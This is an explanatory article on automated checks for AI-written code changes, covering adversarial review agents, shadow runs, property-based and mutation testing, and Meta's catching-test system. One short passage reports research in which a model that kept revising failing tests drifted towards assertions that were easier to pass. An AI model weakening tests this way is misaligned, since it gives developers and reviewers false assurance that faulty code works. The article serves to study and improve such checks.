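# Adversarial review and shadow runs as checks on AI-written code before release

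## What are adversarial review and shadow runs, and where do they sit before release?

Adversarial review and shadow runs are two automated checks on a software change before it reaches users. In adversarial review, an automated agent tries to find a way the change fails, rather than approve or improve it. In a shadow run, the operator of a service sends copies of live requests to the changed code and compares its answers with those of the current version. The operator then discards the changed code's answers, so users see only the current version's. Both checks have become more important because AI coding agents, programs that write and edit code on instruction, now propose more changes than people can read closely. The faults considered here are mistakes in code, not sabotage.

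A *change*, also called a pull request or diff, is an edit to existing code that its author submits for review. The *parent version* is the code just before the change. The *candidate version* is the code with the change applied, which is being tested and is not yet serving users. A *regression* is behaviour that was right in the parent version and is wrong in the candidate version.

Two other terms that use the word "shadow" are easy to confuse with shadow runs. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Shadow symbolic execution is a program analysis method that needs no live requests. It works through an old and a new version of a program together, using symbols in place of actual values, to find inputs on which the two diverge.

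### From submission to full release

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on baskets worth €50 or more before vouchers. Its developers ask an AI agent to speed up the checkout code. While tidying, the agent moves the voucher deduction ahead of the delivery rule. Everything else still works, but a customer with a €55 basket and a 20% voucher now pays for delivery that should have been free, because the code applies the rule to the discounted total of €44.

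The change first meets the shop's automated tests, small programs that feed the code fixed inputs and check the outputs. They cover only the cases someone thought to include. If nobody wrote a test for a voucher near the threshold, the regression passes and the reviewer starts reading with some false confidence. A failure at this stage takes up the author's time but harms no one else. Such failures have become more common. The publisher O'Reilly reported that CircleCI, which runs these test pipelines for other companies, analysed 28 million runs and found throughput up 59% and the share of successful builds down to 70.8%, a five-year low. Those figures cover all code, whether written by people or AI.

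The next step is review, in which a colleague reads the change and judges whether it does what it should. An adversarial reviewer also works at this stage. Approval leads to the merge, which adds the change to the shared copy of the code. The merge checks little beyond whether the change conflicts with other people's edits. After that, a missed fault harms the other developers, who build on top of it.

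The code then goes to staging, a test installation that matches the real one as closely as the team can manage but has test data and no customers. Staging shows whether the new code starts, connects to its database and exchanges data with neighbouring services. Staff can fix the faults they find here before customers are affected, but any they miss stay in the code as it moves closer to release.

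The shadow run is the first step at which the candidate version handles real customer requests. If the run misses the voucher regression, no customer is affected yet. But the run itself can do harm, because requests often have *side effects*, which are anything a request does besides returning an answer, such as writing to a database, charging a card or sending a message. A checkout request that runs twice could charge a customer twice, so the operator has to block such effects in the copy.

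In a *canary release*, the candidate version then serves a small share of real users or machines while the operators watch for errors. Any faults that earlier checks missed can harm these users. Full rollout exposes everyone else to those faults, and at a company like Amazon, a single bad deployment can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026). Many teams skip some of these steps or take them in a different order.

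### The strain on human review

Review is the step that depends most on human time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review at one mid-sized business-software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

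The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed near half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

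He and colleagues found no sign in their measures that more faults were getting through, though one would expect it. The share of changes that undo an earlier one declined slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These measures are coarse, as the researchers acknowledge. They miss incidents, and a growing volume of changes dilutes the share of reversals. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them, so the result may not carry over elsewhere.

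The thinning of review does not seem specific to AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar but milder pattern in a broader sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. The human review rate for changes without traces of AI held steady at about 80%. The rate for changes with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change.

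Open-source practice can be far laxer than that. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged changes that a person and an AI tool wrote together had no review or comment from anyone else. This figure is so far from the previous one that the choice of projects and the definition of a review probably matter more than AI does.

It is harder to establish how many faults then reach users, because most of the figures come from companies that sell a remedy. New Relic, for example, sells monitoring software. For its *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US managers with a say in software purchases, and 82% reported at least one production failure tied to AI-generated code in the previous six months. The survey also counted a wide range of problems as failures. The most common answers included compliance and governance issues, at 30%, as well as integration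 failures and security vulnerabilities.

Undo, which sells debugging tools, sponsored a similar survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. Coleman Parkes ran it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Of those leaders, 81% knew of an incident or outage in the past six months that they linked to AI coding tools (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Censuswide surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for Qodo, which sells code review. In that survey, 89% reported an incident involving AI-generated code, with no time limit, and one in four reported a complete outage (Qodo, 2026, *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*). Checksum (2026), which sells automated testing, surveyed 105 engineering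 leaders. It found that 61% had shipped AI-generated code that caused an incident within 90 days, and 74.3% had at some point withdrawn such code after a failure that their unit tests missed.

None of these headline figures compares AI-written code with code that people write. Two thirds of New Relic's respondents put AI's share of their weekly output between 51% and 75%. At that share, a large company would trace some incident to AI code within six months even if the code were no worse than before. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Flux that did include this comparison. About a third of respondents thought AI created more issues, about a third thought fewer, and the rest saw no real change. Close to a third of the leaders surveyed said they could not keep up with what changed in their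 code from week to week.

### Invented inputs and real ones

Both automated checks are meant to find faults without requiring people to read more. They differ mainly in where their inputs come from. The adversary invents inputs that nobody has sent yet, while the shadow run uses those that users send.

In the shop's case, an adversarial reviewer that notices the reordered steps can try a €55 basket with a voucher and return a *failing case*, meaning a specific input, state or sequence of events on which the candidate version misbehaves. It can do this in March even if the shop sends out vouchers only in November. A shadow run in March would let the change pass, because no live request carries a voucher. But suppose the new code also rejects postcodes with a trailing space, and an old release of the shop's phone app adds one. Someone reading the change would have little reason to think of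 that, whereas the shadow run would expose the problem as soon as a customer with the old app placed an order.

Turning an input into a finding requires some way to decide whether the resulting behaviour is right, which testers call an *oracle*. It may be a specification, a general property (no order ever has a negative total), an older version of the code, or a person. A shadow run uses the current version as its oracle. This takes little work, but the oracle can be wrong in two ways. If the shop had decided to raise the threshold to €60, the two versions would give different answers for a €55 basket, and the difference would be intended. If the current version had always mishandled some basket and the candidate version did the same, the answers would match and the fault would remain.

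Adversarial reviewers have the same problem when they judge a candidate version against its parent. Such a reviewer can produce a *catching test*, which passes on the parent version and fails on the candidate. Every catching test is a *weak catch*, but it is a *strong catch* only if the failure reveals a real fault.

Two numbers describe how well a check does. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real faults, and *recall* is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Take 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and a check that flags 15 (the numbers are invented):

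| | Change has a real fault | Change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 caught | 9 falsely flagged |
| No alarm | 4 missed | 81 correctly passed |

Precision here is 6 out of 15, or 40%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the same check reviews 1,000 changes and only 10 are faulty, it still catches 6, but at the same rate of error it also flags 99 of the 990 sound changes, and precision drops to about 6%. Someone, usually one of the overloaded reviewers, would have to look into 17 or 18 alarms for each real fault. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the faults the check missed. Those come to light later, as incidents, unless researchers test the check on known faults.

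### An early red team

Hostile testing of machine-made code changes is older than today's coding agents. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) described ClearView, a system that repaired running Windows programs without source code or human help. ClearView recorded regularities in a program's normal operation, such as a certain string always having a length of at least one. When a monitor detected a failure, ClearView identified a regularity that the failure had broken and generated patches to restore it. It then ran the patched program and dropped any patch that did not stop the failure or that crashed the program.

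DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired an outside company, Sparta, as a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The team had ClearView's source code and the developers' analysis of its weaknesses. It used ten exploits against the Firefox browser. ClearView blocked all ten and produced working patches for seven during the exercise. It patched two more after changes to its configuration. It could not patch the last because it had no way to express the rule the patch needed to enforce.

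The red team also tried to provoke a patch that would disrupt ordinary browsing. It loaded 57 legitimate web pages, which it had kept from the developers beforehand, in patched and unpatched Firefox. Any difference in display or function would have counted as a successful attack, but the team found none. The exercise thus combined inputs invented by adversaries with a comparison of two versions on ordinary inputs, using the unpatched browser as the oracle. However, the adversaries were people, and they chose the pages themselves rather than sampling what users visited. Even a random sample of 57 pages would rule out only widespread damage, because a patch that broke one page in a hundred would pass the test more than half the time.

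## How does an automated adversary search for a failing case?

Sparta's testers chose their attacks on ClearView by hand. An adversarial reviewer automates this work in a loop. It reads the change, infers its purpose, lists ways it could fail and writes an input or a test for each. It then runs these on the parent and candidate versions, reduces any failing case to a simple form and reports it so that others can reproduce it.

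A small function can illustrate every step. It splits a bill, counted in cents, among n people and gives whatever is left over to the first payer:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    shares = [total // n] * n
    shares[0] += total % n
    return shares
```

Here `//` divides and drops the fraction, and `%` gives the remainder. For 100 cents and 3 people, everyone gets a share of 33 and the first payer takes the spare cent, so the result is 34, 33 and 33. A developer asks an AI agent to simplify the code, and the agent rounds the average instead:

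```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [round(total / n)] * n
```

The only existing test splits 90 cents among 3 people and expects 30 each, which both versions return. But for 100 cents, the candidate version returns 33 each, which adds up to 99. For 200 cents, it returns 67 each, so the group pays 201.

### The steps of the loop

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that carries out most of this loop on changes to Python libraries. It starts from the diff, the list of lines that a change removes and adds, and extracts the names of the functions containing those lines to give the language model the functions to call. Testora skips changes that touch only tests or documentation, as well as changes that touch more than three main source files, which Pradel considered too complex for it. These filters removed 749 of the 1,274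 merged changes sampled from four libraries.

A change's title, description, commit messages and discussion indicate its purpose. The title "Simplify split_bill" implies that the results should stay the same. If the title were "Give spare cents to the last payer", a result of 33, 33 and 34 would be correct even though it differs from the old result.

Next, the reviewer lists ways the change could fail. For the bill, these might include a total that does not divide evenly, a single payer, no payers, and a total smaller than the number of payers. Testora prompts its model for ten ordinary uses of the code and ten unusual ones, then repeats the prompt with a slightly different form of the diff. This produces up to 40 tests per change.

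An adversary doesn't test for kinds of failure that aren't on its list, and some kinds seem to be missing often. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined the tests that coding agents wrote for their own work on AI infrastructure. Fewer than 2% of 5,532 assertions, the statements in a test that compare a result with an expectation, checked memory, running time or network traffic. Those agents were testing their own code rather than attacking someone else's, but an adversary built on the same models may well omit the same checks.

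The reviewer then runs each test on both versions. Testora builds the versions in separate containers so they don't interfere with each other, and compares everything the test prints. It repeats any test that shows a difference, because some outputs vary between runs for irrelevant reasons. Not every test is useful, since only 52% to 81% of them, depending on the library, reached a changed line.

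For a test that passes or fails, there are four possible outcomes:

| Test of the bill function | Parent version | Candidate version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents, 3 people: shares add up to the total | Pass | Pass | This input exposes no fault |
| 100 cents, 3 people: shares add up to the total | Pass | Fail | Catching test, possible regression |
| 200 cents, 3 people: no two shares differ by more than a cent | Fail | Pass | Behaviour has changed, perhaps for the better |
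| 100 cents, 0 people: result is an empty list | Fail | Fail | Old fault, or a wrong test |

A reviewer that relied only on the test for near-equal shares would prefer the faulty code. The parent version returns 68, 66 and 66 for 200 cents, as its developers intended, and fails the test. The candidate version is faulty but passes because it always makes the shares equal.

Once a test fails only on the candidate version, the reviewer shrinks it. If the first failure came from splitting 7,342 cents among 11 people, trying smaller numbers would show that the size of the bill doesn't matter. The smallest failing case is 1 cent between 2 people, where Python rounds a half down to zero and nobody pays. Testora shrinks its tests more crudely, by deleting lines from the end as long as the two versions still give different outputs. It then reports the shortened test, both outputs and a written explanation.

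Pradel ran Testora on several batches of merged changes and found 19 regressions that the developers had missed. He reported the 13 that were still in the code, and the developers confirmed 10 and fixed 8. In the sample of 1,274, a check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The study has no separate figures for AI-written changes.

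### Why a reproduction counts for more than an objection

An adversarial reviewer that only reads code leaves people to check its objections. For example, it might write, "This may lose cents when the total does not divide evenly." The objection is correct, but the author still has to understand it, think of a suitable total and try it out. An incorrect objection would take the author just as much work.

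With an executed reproduction, the machine has done that part. Anyone can run the same call and see 99. If the reviewer had suspected that a single payer would also fail, the run would have shown a correct result, and the suspicion would never have reached a person. The author can rerun the reproduction to confirm the repair and then add it to the permanent tests, which will check for 100 cents the next time someone tries to simplify the function.

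The verdict still depends on the oracle. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an assertion fails, the mistake may lie in the code, the test, the environment or someone's reading of the requirements. The test for near-equal shares comes from a misreading of the requirements.

The search methods below differ in how they choose inputs and in what they use as an oracle.

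### Differential testing

Differential testing gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. For a code change, the two programs are usually the parent and candidate versions. The method needs no specification, and it finds any difference that a tested input exposes, including ones nobody anticipated. In one of Pradel's cases, a change to the scientific library SciPy was supposed to make an entropy function accept new kinds of arrays. No one noticed before the merge that the function now returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same list of numbers.

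A difference may be intended, as with the shop's delivery threshold. Of the 525 changes in the sample that Testora examined in full, 100 produced a difference, and a tool that reported all of them would mostly report intended changes. Testora therefore uses a language model to compare each difference with the stated purpose of the change.

Pradel tested this step on 164 differences found by the tool, of which 25 were unintended. With a single question about intent, the model's precision was 24% and its recall 91%. With five questions, such as whether the difference was more than cosmetic and whether the test used the code as documented, precision rose to 58% and recall fell to 60%. The five-question version recognised about 15 of the 25 unintended differences and raised about 11 false alarms. These figures exclude regressions for which no test produced a difference.

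Testora also found 11 changes that accidentally fixed old faults. A simple comparison would have flagged these changes as suspicious. A newly written function has no earlier version to compare with, so the reviewer needs another source of correct answers.

### Property-based testing and fuzzing

One such source is a *property*, a statement that must hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as follows, where f is the program and P relates its output to its input:

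for every x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x)) holds

In the bill example, x is a pair, the total and n. The pair is valid if the total is not negative and n is at least 1, and P requires the shares to sum to the total. A *generator* draws valid pairs at random, and the oracle checks P on each. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and automatically shrinks any failing input to a simpler one.

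The property exposes the fault without anyone having to think of testing 100 cents and 3 people. The candidate version fails whenever the total is not divisible by n, so with three payers it fails on two totals in three. A hundred random tries would almost certainly find it. But a random generator might run for a long time without finding a fault that appears only for one exact total.

A property rarely covers everything the code should do, so the choice of property matters at least as much as the number of inputs. A function that charged the whole bill to the first payer would also satisfy the sum rule. Some properties, which testers call metamorphic oracles, relate two calls. For example, adding 3 cents to a bill for three should raise every share by 1 cent. This is true of both the parent and candidate versions, so this property would miss the lost cent.

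AI agents can now make that choice themselves. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that picks functions in a Python program, proposes properties, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests. When it judges a failure to be a false alarm, it revises the test. Naziri and colleagues report that the agent's developers ran it on 933 modules and it flagged 984 likely faults. The developers checked 50 of the higher-ranked ones and judged 28 to be real.

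Naziri and colleagues then tried the same agent, with Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. One was cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, a certain setting means every second day of the week from Sunday, so a job with it should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote its own 92-line model of the manual and compared it with cronie. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

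Naziri and colleagues sent the programs' maintainers 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had filed. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have so far confirmed 65 and rejected 3. The raw failures were much less reliable than the reports. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 30 and found that only 9 were real faults. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. These faults were also in existing releases. The result shows that an agent can find properties worth testing, but not how many bad changes the method would stop.

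The method may also depend on good documentation. For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being checked, and in-house code often has far less documentation.

Fuzzing needs even less of an oracle. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and usually checks only for crashes, since hardly any program should crash. On the bill function, it would find that zero payers cause a division error in both versions, but it would not flag the 99 cents. Naziri and colleagues compared their agent with two compiler fuzzers, MetaMut and GrayC. MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC found 4, and the agent found 4, with no crash found by more than one of them. Most of the faults the agent found across the ten programs were wrong results, which crash detection would have missed, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

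Even a crash can be a false alarm. Fuzzers often need a small program to pass their inputs to the code under test. Liang and colleagues note that a machine-written program of this kind may call the code in a way that no real caller would.

### Mutation-guided tests and AdverTest

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests would detect a fault. A tool introduces small faults into copies of code that is assumed to be correct, and each faulty copy is called a *mutant*. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails when run on that mutant. A mutant that passes every test "survives", which shows a gap in the tests. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of valid mutants.

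One mutant of the original bill function omits the line that adds the remainder. The 90-cent test does not kill it, because 90 divided by 3 leaves no remainder. To kill it, a test writer has to pick a total such as 100 and require 34, 33 and 33. This test also fails on the AI's simplified version, which the test writer has never seen. Tests that detect small artificial faults tend to catch real ones too, and mutation-guided testing relies on this, with the original code as its oracle.

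AdverTest, the system in *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), turns the approach into a contest between two agents. One writes tests for a Java method and the other writes mutants, each changing exactly one line. After every round, the test writer receives a description of the surviving mutants and tries to kill them. The mutant writer then changes lines that no test has reached and makes new variations of the faults that survived, but the test writer always has the last turn.

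Chang and colleagues tested AdverTest on 200 real faults from open-source Java projects. They counted a fault as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. AdverTest detected 66.6% of the faults. HITS, the best of the earlier tools based on language models, detected 61.4%, and EvoSuite, a conventional tool that tries to execute as much of the code as possible, detected 44.4%. EvoSuite's tests executed slightly more of the code, but a test can run a faulty line without checking the result.

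A smaller trial on 50 faults, with a weaker model, shows how much the contest contributes. The full system detected 54% of the faults, compared with 26% for the initial tests with no further rounds. Detection reached 34% when the test writer was told which lines its tests had not executed, but nothing about surviving mutants. With mutants from a conventional rule-based tool, it reached 46%, only four faults fewer than the full system, so the advantage of AI-written mutants is less certain than that of the repeated rounds.

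In these experiments, Chang and colleagues gave every tool the corrected version of the code and used the faulty one only for scoring. In their main example, a charting library crashed when one block was wider than its container, and the correction added a call to a function that takes the larger of two numbers. The mutant writer swapped that call for its opposite in one mutant and removed it in another. These mutants in effect recreated the old fault and led the test writer straight to it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but maintain that for most faults, no mutant falls on a line that the correction introduced.

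A reviewer of a new change has the parent version instead. Comparing the change with it works well when existing behaviour has to survive, as with the bill, where the parent version contained the remainder line that was removed. But the parent version may contain nothing that resembles the new mistake, and it doesn't show the correct results for a new feature. I therefore wouldn't read 66.6% as the share of regressions that such a system would stop in practice.

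Deriving tests from the candidate version instead is worse. If an agent runs the simplified function, gets 33, 33 and 33, and records those numbers as the expected result, the test will fail if someone fixes the fault. Repeatedly revising failing tests carries a similar risk. Liang and colleagues describe research in which a model that did this drifted towards assertions that were easier to pass.

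### Simulation with injected faults

Some faults depend more on timing and hardware failures than on the input. If an app saves the three shares of a 100-cent bill one after another and the computer crashes after the second, the database holds only 34 and 33 cents, a fault that no test of the split function alone can reveal.

Deterministic simulation runs the real code in an artificial environment where the tester controls the clock, the network and the disks. The simulator injects faults, such as a lost message or a failed write, at moments that depend on a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed always produces the same sequence of events, so anyone can replay a failure. The oracle is a set of *invariants*, properties that must hold at all times. For the app, one invariant might be that after a restart the database contains either all the shares of a bill or none.

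Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used this method on Helix, a system written by coding agents that stores and delivers streams of messages like Kafka. In the company's own account, *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues report that the agents' first version compiled and passed its unit tests, but simulation then exposed a fault in its write-ahead log, the record used to recover after a crash. The code removed entries from memory before safely writing them to disk. When the simulator made the disk fail at that moment, the code never retried the write and the data was lost. The fix was to work on a copy and leave the original in place. Keles and colleagues consider the fault easy to miss in review but obvious once the simulation exposes it.

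A run takes about five seconds. The team first required every component to pass with 500 seeds and later ran 10 million across all components. If a fault appears in one run in a thousand, 500 independent runs have about a 61% chance of missing it, while millions of runs would almost certainly catch it. But extra seeds help find only the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce and that violate an invariant someone has written down.

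People set out the idea of the system and its invariants: every message that Helix has acknowledged must remain readable, a reader's position in the stream must only move forwards, and a change of the lead server must not lose any writes. They also decided what should happen after a crash at each stage, reviewed and strengthened the simulation, set performance targets and approved changes to the architecture. The agents did the rest, including most of the design drafts and the repairs. Keles and colleagues estimate that this kind of specification takes two to three times as much mental effort as writing the code.

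The account does not say how many faults the simulation found or how many emerged later, so it gives no precision or recall. Helix also ran in Datadog's staging environment, where it handled about 10,000 messages a second but did not serve customers. Keles and colleagues concede that incomplete invariants can lead to false confidence. To address this, they propose monitoring the running system, a service Datadog sells.

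### How to test the adversary's tests

When an adversary reports no failing case, the code may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to expose a fault. Deng and colleagues ran into weak tests when they built InfraDev, a set of 36 tasks in which an agent has to reimplement a real change to software for training or running AI models. In 24 of the tasks, none of the developers' own tests checked a numerical result. Fifteen of the changes were meant to save time, memory or network traffic, and for 13 of those no test checked the saving.

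Deng and colleagues had an agent write additional tests and then attack them with *adversarial patches*, deliberately wrong versions of a code change that still pass all the developers' tests. One real change, for example, sends only the model weights that have changed since the last step. The adversarial patch sends all 65,536 entries when only 655 have changed. The weights still arrive correctly, so a test that checks only the result will pass, and the agent has to write one that counts the entries the code sends.

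Every new test must then meet these conditions:

- It passes three times in a row on the developers' actual change.
- It fails on the code as it was before the change.
- It fails on every adversarial patch.
- It fails on a "hollow patch", which contains all the new functions by name but makes each of them stop with an error.

The hollow patch eliminates tests that only check whether a function exists. For the bill, a hollow version of `split_bill` would accept a total and a number of people and then raise an error. A test that only checks that `split_bill` exists would pass on this version, even though it can't split a bill. An adversarial patch for the sum rule would be the function that charges everything to the first payer, which would force the agent to test the individual shares as well.

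Six AI models produced 216 attempts at the tasks, and 102 of these passed all the developers' tests. The additional tests rejected 33 of the 102, or 32%. This is some of the more direct evidence that an AI-written change can pass its tests and still be wrong.

These checks compare each test with only one correct solution, so they can miss a test that requires some unnecessary detail of that solution and rejects another that is just as good. Liang and colleagues recommend measuring the proportion of independently checked correct programs that the tests wrongly reject, and the proportion of faulty programs that they detect. If the specification for the bill required only that the shares add up to the total, a test that accepted only 68, 66 and 66 for 200 cents would detect the AI's fault but also reject a valid split into 67, 67 and 66.

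Before a merge, a reviewer seldom has even one correct program. For behaviour that should not change, the parent version can serve as the correct solution. For a new feature, the hollow patch still works because it requires only the names of the new functions. But if a test fails on the real candidate version, someone has to decide from the specification whether the test is right.

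## How often do generated failing tests expose real faults?

When a generated test fails on the candidate version, either the code or the test may be wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the code is wrong. Meta has used the paper's system on its backend software since September 2025.

Most test generators write passing tests, which developers can keep to guard against later mistakes. Becker and colleagues call these *hardening tests*. A *catching test* fails on the code change it was written for, so the developer can't merge both and must either correct the code or discard the test.

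### How Meta picks changes and writes the tests

Most changes contain no fault, and it takes many generated tests to find one that does. Meta therefore concentrates on risky changes, using a model trained on earlier changes to flag new ones that look likely to cause a severe failure. Overnight, when the company has spare computing capacity, its system writes tests for every flagged change from the previous day.

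The simpler of the two workflows, which the researchers call "dodgy diff", treats the change itself as a fault. In the bill example, it would treat the simplified function as a mutant of the parent version and prompt a language model to write a test that distinguishes the two. It does the same when a change alters behaviour on purpose, so later steps have to remove the resulting false alarms.

In the intent-aware workflow, a language model reads the code, title and summary of a change, infers what the author wanted, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For "Simplify split_bill", one risk is that the shorter code loses the remainder. The system deliberately builds each fault into the parent version to make a mutant, here by deleting the line that adds the remainder. It then writes a test that passes on the parent version and fails on the mutant, such as one that expects 34, 33 and 33.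 It runs this test on the candidate version and counts a failure as a weak catch.

For comparison, Becker and colleagues ran two of Meta's hardening tools on the parent versions of the same changes for ten days in November 2025. TestGen-LLM writes tests for lines that no existing test executes, and they also ran it without that requirement. ACH writes tests that kill mutants. Neither tool receives any information about the change. The first row of the table covers tests that ACH had discarded over a longer period because they failed on the change. A few of them happened to pass on the parent version, which made them weak catches.

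| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Changes with tests | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not given | not given |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
| TestGen-LLM, must execute new lines | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | not given | not given |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a fault | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
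| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |
| Total | 22,126 | 231 (1%) | | |

Inferring the intent of a change clearly helps. The intent-aware workflow had a weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it wrote tests for, about twice the rate of the next best method. Treating the change as a fault helps much less. That method had a weak catch for 4.0%, compared with 3.6% for the looser version of TestGen-LLM, and the difference could easily be chance.

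According to the paper's abstract, the two change-aware workflows produce four times as many candidate catches as hardening tests. That ratio is per test and holds only against the hardening tools in their normal mode. Against the looser TestGen-LLM, the advantage is about twofold. TestGen-LLM also wrote tests for nearly twice as many changes as the intent-aware workflow, so it produced weak catches on 43 changes, compared with the workflow's 49.

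A weak catch is also poor evidence that a change is bad. In a separate sample of 2,080 changes with known outcomes, 13.4% of the changes that reviewers had accepted had a weak catch, compared with about 11.4% of those that reviewers had sent back or that developers had abandoned, reverted or planned to rework. The gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the researchers suspect it arises because abandoned changes are often half-written and so alter less behaviour that a test could detect.

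### Sorting false alarms from faults

Almost all weak catches were false alarms. In October and November 2025, engineers on the team reviewed 600 weak catches by hand to find what the false alarms had in common. Becker and colleagues list 14 warning signs but don't say how often each occurred.

Many of the signs concern tests that depend on how the code is written rather than on what it does. Such a test might fail unless a function makes a certain number of calls or a list of keys stays in the same order. The language models also often made mistakes with mocks, the stand-ins that replace a database or another service during a test. Other tests failed because the change had deliberately removed a variable or altered a type that they relied on. Sometimes the test runner or a web server had broken down.

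The team turned these signs into a rule-based assessor, a program that searches for them in the change, the test and the test run's record. It also looks for nine patterns that suggest a real fault. One is a value that flips from true to false although the change did not touch the expression that defines it. Another is any difference in results after a refactoring, a rewrite that should not change behaviour. The simplified bill function would match this pattern.

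A second assessor gives language models the test, the details of its failure, the change and the inferred intent. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each rate the likelihood of an unexpected fault as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median. Llama also answers yes or no to whether the failure is unexpected, and the system uses the probability Llama assigns to that answer as a separate score. Each weak catch gets one score from the rules and two from the models.

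The models' scores let the team discard about 70% of weak catches without looking at them. When the researchers checked 600 weak catches, more than 98% of those marked for discarding were false alarms. They caution that a filter that rejected everything would do about as well when nearly all catches are false. They believe their filter lost no real faults, but 70% of 600 is 420, and an error rate of just under 2% would allow for up to eight.

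The three scores hardly agreed. Becker and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 531 weak catches, kappa was 0.01 for identifying false alarms and −0.02 for identifying real faults. The two scores from language models agreed slightly with each other, and neither agreed with the rules. The researchers conclude that the scores probably pick up different things and should be used together, but scores that were mostly noise would disagree in the same way.

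To test this, they compared failures on 150 accepted changes with failures on 106 that reviewers or authors had rejected. For the dodgy-diff workflow, all three scores rated failures as real significantly more often on the rejected changes. For the intent-aware workflow, no score showed this difference, although one rated slightly more failures as false alarms on the accepted changes. The scores therefore give some information about whether a failure is real, but the evidence comes mainly from the dodgy-diff workflow, which produced fewer catches per change. The comparison is also rough, since people abandon changes for many reasons besides faults.

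### Intended change or fault?

Even a perfect reading of the code may not show whether new behaviour is intended. If the shop's free-delivery threshold rises to €60, a test fails in the same way whether the shop decided on the increase or an agent typed the wrong number. The shop's decision may not be recorded anywhere near the change.

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, Meta's team contacted 41 engineers about weak catches that looked promising. Each message described the difference in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. The messages left out the test itself, and only engineers who were surprised by the difference had to look at it.

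Engineers confirmed eight real faults among the 41 cases, or 19.5%. One passage of the paper has seven, but eight fits the percentage. Meta's analysis found that four of the eight would have caused severe failures in production. Of the other four, two led to extra protective code, and developers abandoned the remaining two changes. With so few cases, the true share of real faults could be from about 10% to 34%. The share of severe ones is even less certain, although half is well above the 5% to 20% that the researchers would expect among faults in general. They attribute the difference to the selection of risky changes.

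About one in five of the short messages sent to engineers concerned a real fault, which seems worth the engineers' time. But people first had to sift through the weak catches to find the 41 worth asking about. The 19.5% precision includes their judgement, and the precision of the raw test failures must be far lower. Multiplying 19.5% by the 7.9% of changes with a weak catch would therefore overstate how many changes contain a fault that the system can find.

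How precise a system needs to be depends on how quickly people can dismiss its false alarms. Becker and colleagues would tolerate about ten times as many false alarms about a true value becoming false as about elements changing places in a large data structure, because working out whether the reordering matters takes far longer. Their rules therefore give higher scores to catches that are easy to explain. This keeps interruptions short but makes the system less likely to report real faults that are hard to describe.

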